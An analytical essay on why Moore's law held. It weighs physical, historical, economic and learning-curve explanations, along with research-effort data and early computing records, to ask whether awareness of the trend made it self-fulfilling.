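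Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk-drive maker Seagate, explained the pace differently to Kelly. He said a company takes one to two years to design, test and manufacture an improved product, and almost any engineer can deliver a twofold improvement in that time, while a fivefold or tenfold improvement is very difficult. Kelly objects that engineers in other fields have similar schedules without getting exponential growth. Both may be right, because the technology has to offer repeated doublings, but development time may influence how quickly they arrive.

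Shrinking also accounts for less of the early trend than the physical explanation suggests. In 1975, Moore attributed only five of the sixteen doublings since 1959 to finer lines, so by his count the process Dennard described produced less than a third of the doublings in the fastest period of growth.

Design effort, as well as physics, limited the number of transistors on a device. Until the 1980s, a device with twice as many transistors took about twice as many engineers to design, according to The Shape of Code. Design software removed this bottleneck by letting engineers work with larger building blocks. The Shape of Code estimates that without this software, growth in transistor counts would have stopped in the early 1980s at around 150,000 per device, regardless of how small transistors could be made.

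### Technological determinism and the historians

The steadiness of the trend has also troubled historians, most of whom reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. They generally favour some form of social construction, which holds that people's interests and institutions shape what engineers build. *Technology and the Production of Difference*, for example, denies that any technology has ever been a "natural force".

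Paul Ceruzzi, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, challenged this consensus in a 2005 article, "Moore's Law and Technological Determinism", and restated the problem three years later in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. American culture went through great upheavals in the 1960s, and world politics has changed enormously since, but neither had a visible effect on the curve of chip density. Ceruzzi argued that they should have if social forces shape technology. The article suggested that "the emperor of Social Construction has no clothes", though Ceruzzi later admitted that he didn't believe this and had meant it as a provocation.

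The historian Thomas Misa replied that technical change is "a contingent construction shaped by political forces". In *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, Misa (2019) gives the example of chip companies, which used national and then international roadmaps to aim for the same dimensions at the same time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) adds that Moore and close associates established these roadmaps and promoted Moore's law because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment.

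If companies work harder whenever they fall behind schedule, they could keep a trend steady through political and economic disruption, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature through changes in the weather. A smooth curve would then be weak evidence that society had no influence. But formal roadmaps cannot explain the trend in the decades before they existed, which include the period that Ceruzzi found most striking.

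Thomas Haigh, who co-wrote a history of computing with Ceruzzi, has a reply that covers those earlier years. He argues in Communications of the ACM that there was "nothing natural about this progression", which took vast amounts of money and labour. US space and missile programmes gave integrated circuits their first substantial market. Ceruzzi looked for political events that bent the curve, a method that would miss a political influence present from the start.

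The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, which holds because the leading institutions have agreed to it. Cyrus Mody contrasts this with Kelly's view in IEEE Spectrum, and notes that companies would lack the money and motive to continue the trend if the world economy broke down or demand for microprocessors disappeared. Kelly could accept Mody's point, since he claims only that progress is inevitable in societies that pursue it. The remaining disagreement is about how different a society could be and still get a similar curve. Ceruzzi's evidence bears on this only slightly, because demand for chips grew strongly through all the upheavals he mentions.

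This view also concerns the steadiest measure, the density of memory chips. Ceruzzi (2008) noted that processor speeds had risen less regularly, and reported in *End of an Era* (2011) that the gains in speed had slowed or even stopped. Leakage and heat had interrupted that trend, as a determinist might expect. But chipmakers then chose to use their extra transistors for more cores, which Dennard's rules did not require.

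## The view that markets, learning and research effort produce the trend

Adding cores was partly a commercial decision, because chipmakers needed to turn their extra transistors into something people would buy. Some economists and engineers think ordinary decisions like this explain the whole trend. Companies try to sell better or cheaper chips than their rivals, they learn to cut costs as they make more chips, and growing sales pay for more research. Progress could then be exponential even if nobody aimed for that or noticed it.

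### Why the cheapest chip kept getting denser

Moore based the 1965 forecast on a cost argument of this kind, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that a manufacturer spends the same amount, C, on every chip and its package, and that any component may contain a flaw that ruins the whole chip. If there is on average one such flaw for every M components, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is about e^(−N/M) for a chip with N components. The cost per usable component is then

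C ÷ (N × e^(−N/M))

Adding components spreads C over more of them but lowers the yield. The cost is lowest when N equals M. The table gives the results for M = 50, Moore's estimate of the number of components with the lowest cost in 1965.

| Components per chip | Yield | Cost per component, if the minimum is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2% | 5.0 |

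If engineers halve the rate of flaws, M rises to 100. The cheapest chip then has 100 components, each costing half as much as before. A company that cares only about cost will therefore move to denser chips whenever its yields improve, whether or not it has heard of a trend.

Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, estimated that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components. Because this cost rises steeply on chips with more components, Moore reasoned that the most complex chip on sale would never have many more components than the one with the lowest cost per component. He could therefore use an argument about cost to forecast the complexity of the most advanced chips.

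Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100% and wrote in 1965 that "only the engineering effort is needed". Manufacturers had little reason to make that effort at the time, because a chip's package cost far more than the silicon inside it.

The argument explains why chips became denser, but not why they did so at a steady rate. In the model, the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component doubles every year only if the defect rate halves every year. Moore had no theory that predicted this halving and extrapolated the existing trend.

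Customers also have to want the extra components. In 1995 Moore attributed the industry's progress largely to the physical benefits of shrinking components and to a "fantastically elastic market", where a price cut increases sales by more than enough to make up for the lower price. If halving the price of a transistor leads customers to buy three times as many, revenue rises by 50%, and the manufacturer can spend more on the next improvement.

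### Learning from production

Theodore Wright, who later ran US aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft falls in a regular way as a factory builds more of them. The pattern is now known as Wright's law or the experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), which is 0.8 for a typical b of 0.32. The 200th aircraft then costs 20% less than the 100th, and the 400th costs 20% less than the 200th.

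A factory with constant output would take longer and longer to double its total, so its costs would fall more and more slowly. But Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the result is different if output grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative output starts at Z0 and grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is Z0 × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × Z0^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

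The cost now falls exponentially over time, at a rate of b × g. If cumulative output grows by 40% a year, g is about 0.34. With b at 0.32, b × g is about 0.11, so the cost falls by about 10% a year. A chart of cost against time would look like a slower Moore's law, even though only production experience was reducing the cost.

Walden Rhines, the former chip-software executive, uses the learning curve to argue that Moore's law was inevitable. According to van Gerven, Rhines plotted the inflation-adjusted cost of an electronic switch against the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes through individual transistors to integrated circuits. The points form a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Rhines calls the learning curve "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing, and expects the cost of a switch to keep falling after chips stop getting denser.

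However, the experience curve gives the fall in cost per doubling of total output, not per year. If an industry has made the same number of switches every year for ten years, it will need another ten years to double its total, then 20 more, then 40. The curve could hold while annual progress slowed towards zero. So even if learning is inevitable, Moore's law also requires output to keep growing exponentially, which depends on customers.

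Chips have also improved too much for a typical experience curve to explain. Moore estimated in 1995 that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960. If each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost by 20%, that fall would have taken 72 doublings, so cumulative output would have had to more than quadruple every year for 35 years. No industry could have grown that much. The curve for transistors must therefore be unusually steep, and the idea that all industries learn cannot explain why.

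Wright's evidence is also narrower than the claim Rhines uses it to support. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Rhines's line covers three technologies and many generations of designs, so it must include the results of research as well as manufacturing experience.

### Exponential progress in other industries

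The best evidence that exponential progress doesn't need a famous forecast comes from ordinary products. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, refined sugar and transistors.

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by fitting each to the data available at some past date and using it to predict later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a simple exponential fall over time did nearly as well. Sahal's derivation explains why the two were so close. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of b were close to those that Sahal's formula implied.

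Brewers are unlikely to have been trying to keep up with a well-known curve for the cost of beer, so the result counts against the idea that an exponential trend requires shared belief in it. Such belief may still have made the trend in chips steeper, since the other products generally improved much more slowly.

The database includes only products with at least ten years of unbroken records and a unit that stayed comparable, so it may leave out technologies that stalled or disappeared. Some people in these industries may also have known about the trends, because some managers have used experience curves to forecast their costs since at least the 1970s.

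The data also can't establish that production experience caused the improvement. If output grows exponentially over time, either output or time will predict costs well. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few examples of non-exponential production growth to separate the two. A later forecasting test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

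*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* examined 28 areas of technology and found that Sahal's relationship also held with other measures of effort in place of cumulative production, namely patents and, for integrated circuits, revenue. Cumulative production may therefore be a proxy for something else that grew with it, such as research.

### The wartime experiment

Lower prices can also cause output to grow, because people buy more when a product is cheaper. Suppose that better materials from other industries reduce a product's cost by 10% a year, and that its makers learn nothing from production. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%, sales will grow by about 15% a year. If demand also grows by 15% a year for unrelated reasons, output will grow by about 30% a year.

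A plot of cost against cumulative output would give b as 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. That looks like a typical experience curve, with costs falling by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles, even though production experience had no effect. The economist William Nordhaus used a model of this kind to criticise studies of experience curves.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to solve the problem by studying US military production during the Second World War. Military needs, rather than low prices, largely determined how much the government ordered. Production also rose quickly and then fell, so cumulative output did not grow steadily over time.

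Ford began making an armoured car called the M-20 in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Monthly production had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that the savings came from accumulated experience rather than a high rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues then used three sets of data to estimate how much of the fall in costs went with growing experience and how much went with the passage of time alone. The time component includes any improvement that did not depend on how many units of a product a company had made, such as improvements based on knowledge from other industries.

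| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of total fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products (523 products) | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices paid by branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. A typical experience curve attributes all improvement to production, so it would overstate how much an industry learns by producing more.

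The first two sets of data support this conclusion better than the third. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department to have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was very imprecise. The effect of experience on labour hours remained under the same test.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to chips, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while chipmakers keep introducing new ones. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research on each product, so some of what looks like learning from production could have come from research that grew at the same time.

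People in wartime industry were also aware of cost trends. Government officials often used Wright's law when they negotiated aircraft contracts, so some manufacturers had a customer who expected their costs to fall along a curve. But the government could renegotiate prices after seeing a company's actual costs, which gave the company little financial reason to meet that expectation.

### How trial and error produces a curve

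McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed that blind trial and error is enough to produce an experience curve. In the simplest version of their model, a product has one component, whose cost lies between 0 and 1. At each attempt, an engineer draws a new cost at random from this range and keeps it only if it is lower than the current one.

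If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.05, only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so the cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. This is Wright's law with b equal to 1 and attempts in place of output.

Real components affect one another. In the full model, changing one component also changes the costs of others, so that each attempt alters a group of d components. The engineer keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls. This is much less likely when the group is large, because several random costs have to turn out low at once. McNerney and colleagues found that

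b = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ × d is 1, costs halve with each doubling of attempts. If it is 3, they fall by about 20%, the typical figure for real products. A more interconnected design improves more slowly.

In most designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. An engineer may be able to improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another that affects it, and the easiest route determines how quickly it improves. The component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually holds back the whole product. McNerney and colleagues set d to the number of components involved in that route.

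The model could also explain why progress is regular. If many components are equally hard to improve, their lucky and unlucky periods average out, and the total cost falls smoothly. If a single component is the bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. So a trend can be smooth even if the industry isn't following a schedule.

McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing the model with the designs of real technologies, but did not do so. The engineers in the model also guess at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, unlike real engineers.

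Even if the model is right, progress is exponential over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. When b is one third, halving the cost requires eight times as many attempts in total. If an industry made the same number of attempts every year, its progress would soon slow.

### The growing research effort

Chip research has grown greatly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

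In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, estimating how much of it went to chips at firms that also did other work. They divided the total by the average income of male US graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure of research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

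The number of researchers has grown 18-fold since 1971. If they had remained as productive as they were then, they would have doubled the number of transistors about every six weeks. Other ways of counting the research give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold for the industry. The increase for Intel alone is 347-fold, but this is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was a small new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the total.

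Some critics dispute what the figure means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people now that chips are about 32 million times as dense as they once were. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, objects that Bloom and colleagues compare a percentage rate of growth with an absolute number of researchers. Neither criticism disputes that research effort has increased, which is what matters for explaining the trend.

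The increase contradicts Kelly's description of exponential progress from constant effort. With a constant number of researchers, the same technology would probably have improved more and more slowly.

Similar changes occurred in fields without such a famous timetable. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the improvement achieved per researcher, fell by about 5% a year in plant breeding for higher crop yields, compared with 6.8% a year for chips. An industry can apparently expand its research for decades to offset the growing difficulty of making improvements, without anything like Moore's law to follow.

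Chip research also grew little compared with the progress it achieved. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or only about 14% per doubling. In the trial-and-error model with a typical value of b, halving the cost of a transistor would take eight times as many attempts. Better tools may have let each researcher try more ideas. The physics of shrinking must also have helped, because a single improvement in lithography can make every transistor on a chip smaller.

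### What determined the research budget

Research effort might have grown because chips proved useful in more and more products, which raised sales and gave companies more money to spend on research. Or companies might have known how fast they had to improve and spent whatever that required. Bloom and colleagues provide some support for both explanations. They suggest that the wide usefulness of information technology may have led research to expand, and they remark that people often treat the doubling of transistor density as a target for research programmes.

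Their data fit both explanations because of how they define research productivity:

rate of improvement = research productivity × research effort

If research productivity falls by 6.8% a year, effort has to grow at about the same rate to keep improvement steady. A company with a fixed target would do this deliberately, by hiring more researchers whenever it fell behind. If companies had no target, it may seem unlikely that effort would grow at that rate by chance.

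Growth in research effort could keep the doubling time steady even if nobody chose it as a target. Suppose that each doubling makes the next one 14% harder and that research effort grows by 6.8% a year because sales are growing. If doublings come more often than every two years, difficulty grows faster than research effort and progress slows down. If they come less often, research effort grows faster than difficulty and progress speeds up. The doubling time therefore settles at about two years.

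In this calculation, the growth of research effort determines the slope of the trend. If effort had grown at half the rate, the doubling time would have settled at about four years. Awareness of Moore's law could therefore have made the trend much steeper if it caused budgets to grow faster, but it would have made little difference if they would have grown at the same rate anyway. We can't tell which is true from the 18-fold increase, because it measures how much companies spent and not why they spent it.

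The same mechanism explains the trend's regularity less well. With these numbers, a small departure from the usual pace would take about ten years to shrink by half. A company that checks its progress against a schedule can correct a delay much sooner. Chip sales also go through booms and slumps, so research budgets that followed sales would have been uneven. If companies protected their research during slumps, that would suggest they were spending to maintain a certain pace, although fear of rivals could have had the same effect without any knowledge of the long-term trend.

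Kryder remarked that a disk drive company can usually double performance in one product cycle, which could also explain why the trend is regular. If every company takes about two years to develop a product, and each product is about twice as good as the last, then performance doubles about every two years, even if no one looks further ahead than the next product.

This explanation is weakest on the factor of two, which Kryder supported only with an engineer's sense of what is feasible. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity with each generation, from 4 to 16 to 64 kilobits, so a twofold gain is not a natural limit. Engineers may also regard a certain gain as feasible because their industry expects it, as supercomputer designers did with their customary tenfold gain.

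A company can lose sales by attempting too much as well as too little. Most US manufacturers of 64-kilobit memory chips tried to include innovations to prepare for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead, reached the market well ahead of most US rivals and took most of it. The US companies lost sales to products already on the market, and would have lost them even if nobody had heard of Moore's law. Such competition could keep companies close to a common pace, but it doesn't determine that pace.

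Money limits progress even when the industry has a target. In 1995, when the industry already had a roadmap, Moore warned that "financial realities" would increasingly control the rate of progress. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost $12,000 in 1968, and Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The industry had so far paid for such increases by growing much faster than the world economy. Moore showed that this could not last, because if the trend continued, the chip industry would make up the world's entire output by the middle of the 21st century.

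The same arithmetic limits the effect awareness can have through research budgets. A company determined to keep up with the trend can spend a larger share of its revenue on research, but it can't keep increasing that share forever. Over several decades, research spending can grow only about as fast as sales. To make the trend steeper for that long, awareness would also have to increase demand, as it may have done when software companies wrote larger programs for the faster computers they expected.

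## Was there a steady trend before engineers knew of it?

Awareness can raise demand or research budgets only after people have noticed a trend. If computing was already improving exponentially before then, something else must have started the trend. Awareness could still have kept it going later, or changed its pace.

### Calculating machines before 1945

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. By his estimate, machines became a thousand times as fast as hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. The computation available at a given cost then grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. A thousandfold gain is about 10 doublings and a millionfold gain is about 20, so the doubling time fell from about four years to about two. This acceleration came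 with the first electronic computers, about 20 years before Moore's article.

Moravec's table supports the millionfold gain much better than the thousandfold one. It has only 13 entries from before 1940, and these include a person calculating by hand and the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed but never built. Price-performance in the table rises only about 50-fold from 1900 to 1939, a doubling time of about seven years. Most of that gain came from two 1939 machines that used relays, which are electrically operated switches. By 1929 the improvement was less than eightfold, and by the table's figures no machine before 1919 was better value than hand calculation.

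The economist William Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, found some of it inaccurate and checked it against original sources. He concluded in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), a larger study covering 253 devices, he estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period. The table converts his results into ordinary percentages.

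| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The estimated annual fall before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within the margin of error, the fall could be at most about 2.5% a year, while a four-year doubling time would require about 16%. But the early data are poor. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable price and performance figures for only 12 of the 32 technologies he examined from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differed by up to a factor of three.

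These results weaken an argument by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. As The Technium describes it, Kurzweil worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy and found that the number grew exponentially for 109 years, through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The Technium concludes that a pattern that lasted so long unnoticed must come from more than an industry roadmap.

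The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's data, so the two charts are not independent evidence. Moravec also calls the growth "faster than exponential", not steady, because the doubling time shortened again, to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year in the late 1990s. If Nordhaus is right about the years before 1945, the century that Kurzweil shows as steady was several decades of very slow progress followed by several decades of very fast progress.

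### Computers between 1945 and 1965

The break in the trend is much clearer than anything before it. Nordhaus's statistical test puts it in 1944, although the data can't rule out neighbouring years. Moravec's table shows a change in technology around that time. The Harvard Mark I of 1944 calculated with moving parts, while ENIAC, completed two years later, used vacuum tubes, which switch a current without them. ENIAC was about 1,200 times as fast and cost less than twice as much.

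Progress continued after this jump, which would not be a trend by itself. EDSAC, a British computer of 1949, had the best price-performance in Moravec's table up to that time. By 1965 the best machine was the IBM 1130, which gave about 144 times as much computation for the same money, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. Nordhaus's figures show somewhat faster growth over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports another series, in which performance per dollar has grown about tenfold every five years since 1940, or doubled about every 1.6 years.

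So the price-performance of computers was improving exponentially before Moore published his prediction, at roughly the pace people now associate with Moore's law. Dennard's rules can't explain this early progress either, because these computers used vacuum tubes or individually wired transistors. Most of the progress came before integrated circuits were on sale.

Computer makers may have had an informal sense of the pace before anyone published a curve. Moravec writes that doubling every two years "became an industry given" after the war, and that companies which failed to keep up lost business. He does not say when this happened, but it can't have been as early as 1950, when there were too few electronic computers to extrapolate from.

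By 1966, Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had published a comparison of the performance and cost of computers. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes the data, which cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from the following four years. Most customers rented computer time, so Knight recorded how many seconds a dollar would buy as well as how many operations a machine performed each second. Readers of his articles could have estimated the rate of progress without knowing about Moore's forecast for chips.

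Nordhaus's table shows no sign that Moore's article sped up computing progress at first. Costs fell more slowly in 1965–1975 than in the two decades before, and more slowly still in 1975–1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Changes in measurement may have contributed, because he had to link different performance tests to cover the whole period. When costs fell rapidly after 1985, Moore's law was well known, but personal computers had also created a larger and more competitive market.

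Early computers also varied much more in computation per dollar than later ones. In 1960, the DEC PDP-1 cost $150,000 and the IBM 1620 cost $200,000, but by Moravec's figures the PDP-1 gave about 160 times as much computation per dollar. The 11 machines he lists for 1994 differ by only about a factor of four. Nordhaus also found that the spread between machines narrowed greatly over the century.

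Awareness could have contributed to this change if customers learned what performance to expect and stopped buying machines that fell short. Moravec thinks competition eliminated poor performers faster. The machines had also become more alike, since most of those from 1994 were personal computers with processors from a few suppliers.

### When engineers learned of the chip trend

Engineers gradually became aware of the trend in chips between 1960 and the late 1970s. Moore attended Doug Engelbart's talk in 1960, but according to The Technium, the talk was about the benefits of making circuits smaller, not how quickly they would shrink.

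In 1964 executives from several chip companies made forecasts at a conference in New York. Moore's recollection of the event, quoted in The Technium, shows how little they agreed. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would annually produce 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10.

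If all three had been right, the industry would have needed only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000. Moore considered Haggerty's forecast perceptive and Knowles's ridiculous, but the industry achieved what Knowles predicted, and Haggerty's number was far too low.

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi writes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that many people in the field already knew in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. That may be true of engineers who made chips, but the executives' forecasts were too inconsistent with each other for them to have been planning by a common curve.

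Moore's article gave the industry such a curve in 1965, and within a few years Carver Mead was showing updated versions of it to companies and the military. The name "Moore's law" came only in the mid-1970s. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought it to a wider public in 1977 in articles for Science and Scientific American.

Moore later said he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, or even paid attention to it. This is one man's memory, and some people in computing did plan by trends at the time, including the supercomputer designers MacKenzie studied. But his recollection fits the rest of the chronology. Engineers could have known about the trend from 1965, while the evidence that the chip industry as a whole planned by it comes from later.

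The most complex chips went from a single component in 1959 to about 32,000 in 1975, which is 15 doublings. An average microprocessor in 2021 had 58 billion transistors, about 36 doublings from one component. So roughly two-fifths of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came before awareness of the trend is likely to have had much influence on the industry.

Growth was also fastest in this period. The number of components doubled about every year until the mid-1970s and about every two years afterwards, so awareness can't have caused the steepest part of the trend. It could still have made the later part steeper. Early designers had easy gains, such as using the wasted space between components, and once those ran out, progress might have slowed even more without that awareness.

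### How steady the early chip record was

The start and end of this early growth are better established than the path between them. One of the five points on Moore's 1965 chart is the single component of 1959, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks doesn't count because it was not an integrated circuit. That leaves 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. According to Tuomi, the chip behind the last point was still in development.

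Moore's 1975 chart has a few points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but no chips from 1965 to 1968. In 1979, Moore explained that it had been difficult to find any product from those years that came close to the complexity the industry could achieve.

Tuomi summarises the two reasons Moore gave. A complex chip needed many connections to the rest of the machine, and the available packages had room for only a limited number. Companies also struggled to think of complex chips that enough customers would want. A chip designed for one purpose might sell so few units that its design cost too much per unit.

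Moore wrote that the industry found products that avoided these problems and never solved them. A calculator needed only four chips with about 40 pins each and sold in large enough numbers to pay for the design. Memory chips were easy to design because they repeat the same small circuit many times, and manufacturers could sell the same chip to almost any computer maker.

Moore wanted to show what manufacturers could achieve, so he had a reason to leave out simpler chips. But if a chart omits chips because they fall well below the expected line, the remaining chips will lie close to it, and the trend will look steadier. The chart therefore can't show that the complexity of the chips people could buy doubled every year throughout the 1960s.

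The gap covers the first three years after Moore published his forecast, when the forecast should have started to affect progress if it was self-fulfilling. Yet chips on sale fell behind the line, and they caught up after companies found products with a large market. This suggests that demand mattered more than the forecast in this period.

Noyce's 1977 articles made the record look more general than it was. They reprinted Moore's chart without adding any chips from the two years since he had drawn it. Moore's title had referred to "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's version in Science was labelled only as circuit complexity against time of introduction. Readers could not tell that Moore had chosen the chips for their complexity, or why there were none from 1965 to 1968. Other writers copied the charts widely, so many people first saw the trend in charts that hid its largest irregularity.

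Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid" and that people have chosen and reinterpreted data to make it seem valid. One of his examples is Moore's 1975 breakdown of the growth into three factors, which together imply a chip with 64,000 components, close to the 1965 forecast. But the most complex chip on Moore's chart had about 32,000, so the factor for cleverness should have been about 50 instead of 100.

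That chip was one of the charge-coupled memories that failed, and Intel withdrew it within months. In the same year, Intel introduced a more conventional memory chip with about 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors, again about 32,000 components in total. Moore had forecast ten doublings in ten years, and the industry achieved about nine, whichever chip is counted.

Tuomi's data on later chips is stronger evidence against a regular trend. He examined all of Intel's microprocessors up to the late 1990s and found three different rates of growth. In the first decade after 1971, transistor counts doubled about every 22 months, with large irregularities. After the 80386 family appeared in the 1980s, the doubling time was about 33 months, and within the Pentium families of the 1990s it was about 54 months. Counts then rose quickly again, mainly because Intel began putting more memory on the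 same chip as the processor.

Choosing which date to use for each chip can also make a trend look straighter. Tuomi notes that 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but their sales peaked around 1983. If the number of components doubles every two years, moving a chip by seven years changes its position relative to the trend line by a factor of about 11.

The kind of exponential growth that Kurzweil describes doesn't require a fixed doubling time in every decade, so these problems don't refute it. Tuomi's own figures show this. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every two years predicts about 52 million in 2000, and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. That is an error of about seven months' progress after 29 years. The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months predicts more than 1.4 billion.

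Tuomi is therefore right that the pace varied a lot, but he goes too far in rejecting Moore's law altogether, because the doubling time still averaged close to two years over the long run. Most of the variation he found in microprocessors comes from after 1977, when the law was well known, so awareness of it did not keep every type of chip close to the trend.

### Disk drives and DNA sequencing

Kelly gives two more examples of trends that began before people noticed them. One is the amount of data that fits on a magnetic disk, which has grown exponentially since 1956. That was nine years before Moore's article and about half a century before people named the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder of Seagate.

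However, the history Kelly gives undermines his example. From 1956 to 1991, IBM set the pace of improvement in disk density at about 25% a year. IBM owned the patents, and this rate let it keep its profits comfortably high. Density would have doubled about every three years at that rate and grown roughly 2,500-fold over the period.

IBM's managers could have followed a curve that nobody outside the company knew about. They may have chosen the rate in advance, or found a pace that suited the company and kept to it. Either way, the trend could have been steady because of a dominant company's decisions. The date a trend was named therefore doesn't reliably show when people began to plan by it.

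DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in DNA, is a better example. The biophysicist Rob Carlson charted the falling costs of sequencing and synthesis (making DNA). He told Kelly that when he first published the curves, reviewers said they knew of no evidence that sequencing costs were falling exponentially. Carlson concluded that the trend had continued "even when people disbelieved it".

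Carlson attributes most of the fall in cost to new methods, cheaper chemicals and machines that process many pieces of DNA at once. Cheaper computers explain little of the trend, and he thinks the end of Moore's law would have had little effect, except perhaps on the analysis of the results.

The makers of sequencing machines may have known of the trend even though the reviewers did not. A manufacturer knows what its own machines cost, and could have set targets from its own records or its competitors' prices. Still, a trend unfamiliar even to reviewers in the field is unlikely to have depended on a widely shared forecast like the chip industry's. Sequencing supports the view that exponential progress can happen without such a forecast, but we can infer little from it about whether a forecast would have made progress faster.

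### Why a straight line found afterwards proves little

In each of these examples, someone noticed that past data formed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart and then drew attention to it. People rarely publish charts of technologies that improved unevenly, so the famous examples make steady progress look more common than it is.

According to The Technium, when Moore made his original discovery he was tracking the number of transistors made, the cost of each transistor, the number of pins, the speed of the circuits, the number of components per wafer and the number of components per chip. Only the number of components per chip was forming a neat curve.

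Suppose that each of these six quantities grew irregularly, with a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3 being equally likely in any year. The four points from 1962 to 1965 cover three years of growth. The chance that a given quantity grows by the same factor in all three years is

3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9

The chance that at least one of the six does so is

1 − (8/9)⁶ ≈ 51%

Even without any real regularity, a person who looked at six unrelated quantities would have about an even chance of finding one that formed a perfectly straight line. The quantities Moore tracked were related to one another, so the actual chance may have been different. But the example shows that four points on a straight line are little evidence of a steady trend when someone has picked them from several sets of data.

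A longer record is stronger evidence of a steady trend, because luck is unlikely to produce a straight line over many decades. The evidence is also stronger if the technologies were not chosen for their straight trend lines. Nagy and colleagues did not require costs to have fallen steadily when they chose their 62 technologies, so these are better evidence in this respect than Kelly's examples.

The best protection against hindsight is to make a forecast and see whether it comes true. Later readers can be sure the forecast came first only if it was published, but people may then act on it and help make it true, which makes it hard to tell whether the trend depends on awareness.

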